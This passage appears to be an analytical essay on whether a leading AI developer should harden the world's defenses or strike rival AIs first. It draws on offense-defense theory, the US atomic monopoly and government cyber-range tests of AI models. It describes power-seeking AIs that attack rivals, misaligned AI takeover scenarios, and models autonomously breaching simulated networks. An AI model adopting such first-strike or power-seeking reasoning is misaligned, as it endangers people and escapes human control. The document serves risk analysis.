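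*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that the cost of a given image classification capability fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, which means it halved about every six months. At that rate, a follower with half the leader's budget would be about six months behind, and one with a tenth of it about 21 months behind. To stay 18 months ahead through spending alone, the leader would have to spend about seven times as much as the follower, which is plausible against a small group but much less so against a state or a large company. These rough estimates assume that both sides know the same methods and that nobody steals or publishes a model, and image classifiers may be a poor guide to other systems.

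None of these times is known in advance, so a lag that is long enough on average may still be too short. Suppose attack time averages 6 months, defense time 8 and the lag 6, which is three times the 2 months that the averages require. If the three vary independently along bell curves, with standard deviations of 2, 4 and 2 months, the defense would be ready in time in only about 79 percent of cases. To raise that to 95 percent, the leader would need an average lag of about 10 months. Researchers can measure some of the inputs today, such as the gap between closed models and open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download), but estimates of attack and defense times for systems that don't exist yet are mostly guesswork. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make only a provisional case that attacks will be faster than defenses, and they base it on cybersecurity.

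### Why the leader in the model attacks

In a later version of the model, each AI can attack, defend or pursue other goals, and picks whichever has the highest expected value. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader would usually attack. Victory is by far its best outcome, because it can then pursue its goals without interference. A failed attack and a successful defense both leave it facing a hostile rival, so the worst result of attacking is about as good as the best result of defending.

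The conclusion depends much more on these values than on the time comparison. In one of the paper's examples, an AI expects the lag to last months while attack and defense take days, with defense about twice as fast. It assigns a probability to each of the six possible orderings of the three times, which gives a first strike at least a 92 percent chance of success. Under the same probabilities, a leader's defense would have at least a 98 percent chance of holding, because that is the combined probability of the four orderings in which defense time is shorter than the attack time, the lag, or both. With the paper's values, this leader would still attack, even though it could be almost certain of its safety by defending.

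The decision reverses if the leader values the outcomes differently. The scores below are illustrative. The first column of scores follows the paper's ranking, and the second describes a leader that wants to avoid war.

| | Leader that seeks power | Leader that wants to avoid war |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and wins | 100 | 60 |
| Strikes and fails | 50 | 20 |
| Defends and holds | 50 | 90 |
| Defends and falls | 0 | 0 |
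| Expected value of striking, 92% chance of winning | 96 | 57 |
| Expected value of defending, 98% chance of holding | 49 | 88 |

An aligned leader has reason to be closer to the second column, because a strike could kill people or start a wider war, and the follower might turn out to be harmless. The ranking is reasonable for the AIs the paper describes, which seek power and regard any capable rival as an obstacle, but we can infer little from it about what a cautious company or government should do.

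But a leader that prefers peace may still do better by striking if hardening is unlikely to work. With the scores in the second column, defending is better only if it gives the leader more than about a 63 percent chance of survival. In the model, a leader that defends survives if its defense is ready in time or if the follower never attacks. If the defense is certain to be late and the follower has a 30 percent chance of attacking, the leader survives 70 percent of the time and should still defend. If the chance of attack is 50 percent, the leader does better by striking. Its decision then depends heavily on how likely the follower is to be misaligned, which may be very hard to find out.

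Modeling a single round leaves out later consequences that could make attacking less or more attractive. In practice, a failed strike could provoke retaliation and leave the leader much worse off than a successful defense would. But a follower that survives might later overtake the leader, which makes a successful strike more valuable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves say that the expectation that the leader will almost always attack holds only if failure carries no substantial penalty, and they suggest increasing that penalty, for example through trade that an attacker would lose.

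They also hope the strike doesn't happen, because they think humanity is probably safer if many AIs survive, though long wars between AIs could still kill bystanders. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Whether this is safer depends on the offense-defense balance. The aligned tenth can protect people if defense is easy, but if one successful attack is enough, the other nine-tenths would bring disaster. If the leader is already known to be aligned, the comparison changes, because the chance of a good outcome from its victory would no longer be only 10 percent.

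#### The follower's choice

A follower that prepares an attack has no defense, so the leader may destroy it before the attack is ready. The authors therefore expect followers to attack rarely. That restraint comes from fear of the leader and would disappear if followers knew the leader would never strike. A leader that relies on hardening may therefore want to keep some ability to strike, or at least not publicly rule out striking, even if it never intends to do so.

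Uncertainty about who is ahead restrains both sides. In an appendix to the draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an AI that is certain the gap between it and its rival is six months but sees only a 50 percent chance that it is the one ahead. Defending becomes more attractive to it because the rival might attack first. They recommend keeping AIs unsure of whether they are ahead and of each other's capabilities.

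This advice conflicts with inspections and arms control, which work by giving rivals more information. They conflict because the advice assumes that AIs won't bargain. The paper defends that assumption with two reasons for war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995: each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can trust the other to keep a promise. A follower that makes concessions can still be attacked afterwards, so it gains nothing by making them. If inspectors could verify capabilities, or if AIs could bind themselves to agreements, both problems would shrink and secrecy would do more harm than good. For a leader that wants to avoid war, working on verification and binding agreements looks more useful than secrecy.

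### What happens when both sides invest more

The Lag-Attack-Defense model treats attack and defense times as given, but they depend partly on how much effort each side makes. AI greatly increases how much effort a given budget can buy. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more.

Under many definitions, the offense-defense balance is a fixed ratio that doesn't change as both sides invest more. If a state needs $3 million to overcome a neighbor's $1 million, the balance is three to one, and $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the fixed ratio with a *contest success function*, which takes what each side invests and gives the attacker's expected success. In two simple models, one of ground invasion and one of software flaws, they find that equal growth in investment helps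 the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In the invasion model, an attacker can try to break through at several points along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces, up to the number of troops that can usefully fit at one point, but needs more troops than the defender wherever it fights. Suppose there are ten points with room for one unit of force at each, and the defender has a two-to-one local advantage. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point, and 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with five each, nothing gets through because the defender is strong enough at every point.

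Software works in a similar way. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not found. If *N* is the number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are the efforts of attacker and defender, measured in the number of flaws each can expect to find, then the attacker can expect to hold

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

flaws that the defender doesn't know about. The first part is what the attacker finds and the rest is the share that the defender missed.

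The earlier example of a program with ten flaws assumed that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The table uses 100 flaws, and its last column assumes that the defender fixes only 80 percent of those it finds. If each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, only the attacker finds 100*p*(1 − *p*) of them on average. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

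| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Open flaws the attacker knows, if the defender fixes all it finds | Open flaws the attacker knows, if the defender fixes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 |

With 80 percent repair, about 21 usable flaws remain even when both sides find nearly everything, more than twice as many as when both searched badly. If defenders fixed less than half of what they found, the attacker would keep gaining as both sides' searching improved, and there would be no defensive phase. So a leader that gives everyone an excellent tool for finding flaws may make them less safe if they can't act on the results. This is a real possibility, since only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, according to a UK government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

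The model also bears on an older dispute about whether it is worthwhile for defenders to search for flaws. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers will seldom have found the same flaws as defenders, so fixing them hardly slows an attacker down. He is right at *p* = 0.1, where the defender removes only one of the attacker's ten flaws, but at *p* = 0.9 the defender removes 81 of 90. AI could move defenders from the first situation to the second, but they would have to pass through the intermediate values of *p*, where the attacker is left with the most flaws.

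A lag helps here because the two sides don't have to reach the same stage at the same time. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the leader's tool finds 90 percent of them while the follower's finds only 50 percent. If the leader shares its results and the owners fix everything it found, the follower can find only 5 of the remaining flaws (100 × 0.5 × 0.1), compared with 25 if both tools found 50 percent. This is probably the best formal argument for using a lead defensively. It holds only if the fixes are in place before the follower starts attacking, so the inequality for a defending leader still applies.

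Garfinkel and Dafoe mention another effect that could help defenders. Automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, and greater overlap between the two sides' discoveries leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about. At *p* = 0.5, if the defender found 80 percent of the attacker's 50 flaws instead of the 50 percent expected by chance, the attacker would be left with 10 instead of 25. For this reason, they consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. A leader could increase the overlap by giving defenders the same tools that attackers are likely to use.

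The model's main weakness is its assumption that the number of flaws never grows. Programmers keep adding features, which can introduce new flaws, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that security fixes can too. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders gain the long-run advantage only if they can find flaws faster than new ones appear. AI may make this harder by producing much more code, or easier by producing better code.

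#### Where the pattern may not apply

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling. A defender must be able to stop an attack along any line it fully covers. With enough investment, it must be able to cover every line. At lower investment, gaps must remain in its coverage. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it gets through along any line, and fail if it is stopped along all of them.

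Missile defense probably fails the requirement that the defender can cover everything. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let two through on average, and a thousand fired at a thousand let 200 through. To stop every missile, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

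The paper leaves attacks with pathogens to future work, and it isn't obvious how its conditions apply to them. Preparing a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen resembles patching a program with endless flaws, so the defender may never cover everything. Filters and protective suits are more like a wall because they don't have to be designed for each pathogen. A leader that hopes extra investment will eventually favor defense in biology should probably put more of that investment into filters and suits.

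### Is a shift toward defense always good?

Pushing toward defense may not be good from every starting point, contrary to the earlier claim. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. Both are best off when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter attack. They are worst off when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to pay for large armies to keep the peace and any war that does break out is large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper, so the states are somewhat better off than when the advantage is moderate.

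If this is right, a leader that starts from extreme offense dominance and hardens the world only partway could make things worse for rival states. The result matters less when the follower is a misaligned AI. A quick, cheap war is tolerable only if the loser survives it, and an AI takeover might be quick, cheap and permanent. Partial hardening still seems better than none against that danger, but a leader should prepare for an expensive and unstable period before its defenses are complete.

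### Many followers, and defenses that wear out

With more than two AIs, attacking and defending both become harder for the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that a leader that wants to win outright has to defeat every rival before that rival completes a defense, while dividing its resources among the attacks. They expect that adding AIs makes attacking less attractive and defending more attractive. But a leader that defends has to stop every attacker. If 20 followers each have an independent 1 percent chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep the total below 1 percent, the leader would have to reduce each follower's chance to about 1 in 2,000.

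Falling training costs also add followers over time, so a leader may face two in the first year and fifty a few years later. The required lag applies to the first dangerous follower. After that, security depends on how reliable the defenses are against all of them.

Correlation between followers usually reduces the chance that anyone succeeds. If the 20 followers all run copies of four underlying models, and followers with the same model succeed or fail together, there are only four independent chances, and the probability of at least one success falls from 18 percent to about 4 percent. The average number of successful attacks stays the same, however, so when attacks do succeed, more of them happen at once. Correlation therefore lowers the risk of a catastrophe that needs only one success, but it may increase the harm from attacks that society could survive one at a time. Five simultaneous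 power grid failures, for example, may be worse than five spread over several years.

The followers' chances can also be correlated because they all face the same defense. Suppose the leader is 90 percent sure that its defense is sound, in which case every attack fails. If the defense has a hidden weakness, each follower has a 10 percent chance of getting through. Any single follower then has a 1 percent chance of success, as before, but the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 9 percent. That is half the figure for independent followers, and close to the 10 percent chance that the defense has a weakness. Testing the defense thoroughly, or adding another that is unlikely to share its weakness, would therefore lower the risk more than slightly reducing the number of followers.

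The Lag-Attack-Defense model also assumes that a completed defense lasts forever. Some defenses weaken because attackers become more capable, owners stop maintaining equipment, or new software brings new flaws. If this raised each follower's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds would rise from 18 percent to 46 percent. Even a defense that doesn't weaken faces repeated attempts. If the 1 percent is a yearly chance and all 20 followers keep trying independently, the chance of at least one success over ten years is 87 percent.

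A leader may need to win the race between attack and defense many times. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every year, and each one takes followers 6 months to turn into an attack and takes the world 24 months to defend against. The leader would need to stay more than 18 months ahead, with two defensive programs always running at once. A lead that was long enough for the first capability might shrink below 18 months by the third. The leader would then have to find a defense that covers several capabilities together, persuade the followers to slow down, or consider a strike again.

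## What the history of war and the atomic monopoly shows

Formal models assume how easy attack is and derive what rivals should do. Political scientists have studied how rivals behaved, mostly by comparing periods when conquest was easier with periods when it was harder. Their results conflict, partly because they disagree about when conquest was easier. For an AI leader, the closest precedent is probably the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union then caught up, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war even though neither had a reliable defense against nuclear attack.

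### Does easy conquest lead to war?

Jervis's 1978 article was about the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. He argued that the dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He supported this with historical examples rather than a systematic test. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, complained that later scholars had relied mainly on World War I both to generate and to test their hypotheses.

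In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) tried three broader tests. For Europe, he judged whether military conditions and diplomacy favored attackers or defenders in each period, and which side leaders at the time believed had the advantage. He counted diplomacy as favoring defenders when outside powers were likely to come to a victim's aid.

| Period | Military conditions favored | Diplomacy favored | Overall advantage | Overall advantage, as leaders saw it | War among great powers |
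|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers | High |
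| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Great powers fought little in the three periods when leaders thought defenders had the advantage, and more in the four when they thought attackers did. The real balance matches the amount of war less closely because of 1890–1918, when leaders expected quick victories and got trench warfare. Van Evera concludes that beliefs about the balance matter more than the balance itself. But only the 1890–1918 row of the table distinguishes the two explanations. The scores are also his own estimates, and he made them knowing which periods had been violent.

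His second case is ancient China, which had about two hundred independent states in the eighth century BCE. Mass infantry, conscription and better siege engines made conquest easier, and by the late fifth century seven states were left. One of them, Qin, conquered all the others between 230 and 221 BCE. This is about the closest historical example of a leader that attacks every rival and wins, though Van Evera considers it a weak test because so little is known about the society. His third case is the United States, which has oceans on two sides and fought other great powers only three times in two centuries, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five. He accepts that democracy, or having no great power next door, might explain this just as well.

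Van Evera gives ten reasons why easy conquest should cause war, and several of them apply to an AI leader. One is that small changes in strength matter more when conquest is easy. Suppose a state has twice its rival's forces but expects to have only half its rival's forces in a few years. If attackers need a three-to-one advantage to win, the state will still be safe. If they need only one and a half to one, the rival will be able to conquer it, so the state has a reason to strike now. Easy conquest also makes states more secretive and quicker to break agreements. They insist on stricter verification, but their secrecy makes verification harder. So the inspections and treaties that could spare a leader from having to strike may be harder to get when attacking is easy.

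Fearon reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Europe. He took long wars of attrition between evenly matched states as evidence that defense had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that offense did. By this measure, defense dominated from 1648 to 1789, when wars were frequent and bloody. Offense was stronger from 1815 to 1914, when wars were rarer and, on average, less bloody. His explanation is that a strong offense makes war more dangerous for rulers. An eighteenth-century king could fight over a border province with little risk to his throne, but after Napoleon a losing ruler was more likely to see an enemy army in his capital.

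Van Evera finds this logic sound but says that very few policymakers ever argued that way. The restraint Fearon describes also depends on having something to lose, and a misaligned AI may have nothing to lose.

Most other tests have found evidence against the theory. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, improvements in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He found that technology can occasionally favor one side, but leaders' beliefs about the technological balance had little effect on the likelihood of war. In *Offense-Defense Theory*, Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) statistically modeled the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the whole international system, and their results also cast doubt on the theory.

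Easy conquest may well have contributed to some wars, but the evidence is too mixed to show that the offense-defense balance is the main cause of war and peace. This matters less for an AI leader than it might seem, because these studies measure how often states choose to attack, and the leader also needs to know whether a follower's attack would succeed. Europe offers little evidence about attacks that are easier than defense. Van Evera calls a period offense-dominant when conquest is merely easier than usual, and he says it is almost never easier than defending. By his count, no great power has permanently lost its sovereignty since 1789, and unprovoked aggressors have overrun only one, France, in 1870–71 and 1940. This record includes almost no attacks that take few resources and that a society cannot survive.

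### Telling a lead from a balance

Van Evera and Fearon disagree about the nineteenth century partly because they measure different things. Van Evera includes diplomacy in the offense-defense balance. Fearon had objected to an earlier version of this definition, because saying that defensive diplomacy causes peace comes close to saying that states fight less when they try to avoid fighting. He wanted to restrict the concept to things states don't choose, such as geography and available technology.

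Fearon also warned against confusing the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. Historians often say that tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, because Germany used them to overrun its neighbors. Yet many analysts thought that defenders had the advantage on the Cold War front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had tanks and knew how to use them. In his view, the German victories may show only that Germany understood how to use tanks before its neighbors did.

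An AI leader could misread its own success in the same way. Suppose its system can break into 90 percent of the networks it tries while nobody uses anything similar for defense. That success rate would reflect the size of its lead. If giving the same system to the networks' owners cut the rate to 5 percent, the technology would favor defense. To find out whether a capability favors offense or defense, the leader has to test it with both sides equipped.

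*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) argues that critics exaggerate the difficulty of measuring the balance. It defines the balance as a cost ratio, comparing the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the forces the defender has deployed. According to Fearon, Glaser and Kaufmann would calculate this ratio assuming that both sides use their technology as well as possible. That assumption deals with the tank problem, but a leader has to protect hospitals and power companies that may not use their technology that well.

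The political scientist Stephen Biddle thought that how armies use their weapons often matters more than which weapons they have. In *Military Power* (2004), he compared a German offensive of March 1918 with a British attack in Normandy in July 1944. The Germans broke through British lines with hardly any tanks. The British in Normandy had far more tanks than the defenders but failed against a deep, well-prepared defense. An organization that has every software fix available but doesn't install them would have a similar weakness.

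Rebecca Slayton made a related argument about cyber operations in 2017, emphasizing the skill of the organizations on each side. Her main case was Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. She estimated that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But she also thought both sides valued the outcome at roughly a hundred times what they spent. If so, the cost ratio may have had little influence on what they did. The costs are also hard to establish, and Lohn reports that estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million.

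### What remains if there is no single balance

Some critics go further and say that there is no such thing as *the* balance, even within one domain, because it depends on who is attacking whom and what the attacker wants. Suppose that causing a one-day blackout in one city costs an attacker $1 million, and preventing it everywhere would cost $10 billion. A national blackout lasting months might cost the attacker $2 billion and take only $500 million to prevent, if a stock of spare transformers is enough. The same power grid is then offense-dominant for small attacks and defense-dominant for catastrophic ones. (All these figures are invented.)

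Strengthening one defense can also weaken another. A state with biological weapons may hold back from using them because an epidemic would spread to its own people. If it protects its people with filters and vaccines, it loses that reason for restraint, and countries without the same protection are in more danger. This is another reason for a leader to spread biological defenses widely instead of protecting its own country first.

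Even in software, Lohn's review found no single answer to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers (for example, they can choose when and whom to strike) and nine that it favors defenders (for example, they design the networks on which the fighting takes place). He also collected 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each argument and claim. The 44 effects he expects point in different directions, and he calls his judgments preliminary.

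The choice between hardening and preemption requires a separate judgment about each kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe, based on the defenders that actually exist. It doesn't require deciding whether AI favors offense in general. If the critics are right, that question is a mistake, and a leader should distrust any argument that depends on the answer. Lohn prefers to ask which way AI shifts the balance, but knowing that isn't enough to judge each kind of attack.

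Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the offense-defense balance rarely changes. He pointed out that the share of people killed in war has fluctuated over the past six centuries with no lasting trend, although weapons have changed enormously. By this reasoning, AI is also likely to help offense and defense about equally.

Death rates are a poor measure of the balance, however, because they also depend on how often states choose to fight. If a new weapon doubled the deaths in each war but led leaders to start half as many wars, the average death rate would stay the same. Nuclear weapons may have had a similar effect, since they made killing far easier and wars between great powers became rarer.

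Another objection is that we can learn little from wars between humans about an attacker that does not depend on people surviving. Tabarrok's six centuries of data contain no such attacker. The slaughter of the American buffalo might be a better comparison, since the hunters did not depend on the herds surviving.

This objection seems right about the worst case, but offense-defense reasoning is still useful there. For example, a misaligned AI that wanted to use nuclear weapons would first have to take control of them, and whether people could prevent that is an ordinary question about attack and defense. Humans would also start with the advantage of controlling the weapons, the factories and the power supply. The history of war is therefore weak evidence that followers will be harmless, but it also doesn't show that defending against them is hopeless.

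### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, which would have made the American lead about eight years instead of four. Spies in the American program had helped the Soviet Union catch up, and its first bomb closely copied an American design.

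The United States, then the leader, first tried to get an agreement. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to accept inspectors while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working.

Some Americans favored a preventive attack, but the government decided against it, partly for practical reasons. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and fewer than 200 when the Soviet Union first tested one. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that President Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that their forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In September 1950 Truman said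 publicly that the country did not believe in preventive war.

The United States had a weapon that nobody could defend against, but that did not give it a first strike that worked. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a successful attack permanently disables the target. American bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities, but they could not reliably have ended Soviet power. An AI leader could have the same problem if it could damage a follower's datacenters but not keep the follower from rebuilding.

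American officials also discussed preventive war mostly after a strike had become riskier. Van Evera dates the discussion to 1949–54 and says it was seldom serious. Most of those years came after the Soviet atomic test, which made the danger vivid but also made a strike more likely to bring atomic retaliation. A leader that waits for clear proof that a follower is dangerous may likewise find that retaliation has become more likely.

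#### How the follower became tolerable

To make a Soviet bomb tolerable, the United States relied on deterrence, the threat that any attack would bring unacceptable punishment, rather than on a defense against the bomb. In the model's terms, the defense time was indefinitely long, so no lag would have been enough. Each superpower eventually built a *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb an all-out nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Van Evera argues that this capability was cheap to maintain and made conquest between great powers virtually impossible.

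For that reason he counts nuclear weapons as a huge advantage for defenders, although they are as offense-dominant as a weapon can be if the balance is measured by the cost of stopping an attack. Both descriptions are correct, because a nuclear attack is very hard to stop and very hard to gain anything from. Fearon adds that the difficulty of gaining from an attack depends on how states deploy the weapons. Bombers crowded onto exposed airfields would tempt each side to strike first, while forces that can survive an attack remove the temptation.

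Deterrence did not end the Cold War rivalry. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press ask why the superpowers kept racing so hard if mutual destruction had made them safe, and they expect newer technology to weaken deterrence. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of such a war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one (0.99⁷⁷). At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been about 10 percent. So the record is some evidence against an annual risk as high as 3 percent, but it can't rule out 1 percent, which adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

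#### Would deterrence work on an AI follower?

Much of the Cold War logic may still hold when the follower is a nuclear-armed state in control of its AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defense against them. Nobody could test such an operation in real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, a leader could tolerate such a follower without first winning the contest between attack and defense, though it would have to live with a permanent threat.

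That argument depends on governments believing it. In the same collection, the strategist Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack a rival's AI project because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. This would resemble 1914, when leaders acted on a false belief that attacking was easy. A state leading in AI therefore has a reason to show nuclear-armed rivals that it is not trying to neutralize their deterrents.

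Deterrence is much less promising against a misaligned AI acting on its own, because it may have nothing like the cities and government that Soviet leaders had to protect. If it has copies in countries that did nothing wrong, the leader could punish it only by harming bystanders. Punishment also requires knowing who attacked. A nuclear missile usually has an identifiable owner, but Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination can remain covert. If an AI attacked through hired humans or hacked machines, the leader might not know whom to threaten.

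The first Soviet bomb was also unusually easy to detect. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the 1949 test, and the Soviet Union still needed years to build a large arsenal and bombers that could reach American cities. Both governments used that time to adjust. An AI can pass a dangerous threshold without leaving a physical trace like fallout for others to detect, and it might then spread within days.

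The United States also had only one follower to deter at first, the Soviet Union, since Britain, which tested a bomb in 1952, was an ally. An AI leader might have to deter many followers at once.

The atomic precedent is most useful for the period when a misaligned AI still depends on a government or company that the leader can deter and that can still shut the AI down.

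## Controlled tests of AI in software attack and repair

How long a lead has to be depends on how long attack and defense take, which nobody can measure yet in most domains. Software is a partial exception, because researchers can copy a program or a network, have an AI model attack or repair it, and record how far the model gets and what that costs. The published tests reveal much more about attack than about repair, and they rarely include a stronger model defending against a weaker one, which is the case that matters most to whoever holds the lead.

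### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (word fragments), and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

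A newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions could easily differ that much by chance. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. This is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never completed that range.

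Neither network had active defenders or the security tools that companies often have. The model started with network access and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

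| Range | Protection | Active defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | None | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | None | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong, including automated protection on each machine | None | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for those by GPT-6 Astra. The ratio of $168 to five months of work is a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, because much of that work presumably went into creating a realistic simulation, which a real company doesn't have to do.

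Several conditions made the attack easier. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were disabled. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

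The most important limitation is probably that the tests had no active defenders. If a security team had a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours would stay hidden about 1 percent of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours about 20 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would stay hidden about 57 percent of the time. A faster attacker therefore weakens any defense that relies on noticing it, unless it is also easier to notice.

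There is little evidence on how well the models evade detection. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52 percent of evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 percent, although Astra was much better at most other kinds of attack. If this pattern holds more widely, the models' ability to attack networks with alert defenders may be improving more slowly than the range results suggest.

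### What a lead is worth in software

AISI also measures the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. It uses 95 short, self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

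In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. It had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them. Fewer than half of the human completion times were measured; the rest are experts' guesses.

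AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the leading model can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the lagging one can. A lag of 6 to 10 months would have meant roughly 2.4 to 4.4 times as long.

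Being able to do tasks twice as long can be a decisive advantage on a particular target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor from the same year, GPT-6 Astra, always did. A leader with the newer model might therefore fix such a network before a follower with the older one could break into it.

### Attacks on real software

Results on simulated networks may not carry over to products that companies have spent years securing. Irregular tested this with 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Sol solved 14 percent of the challenges Irregular had rated easy and 17 percent of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63 and 39 percent. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top difficulty category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

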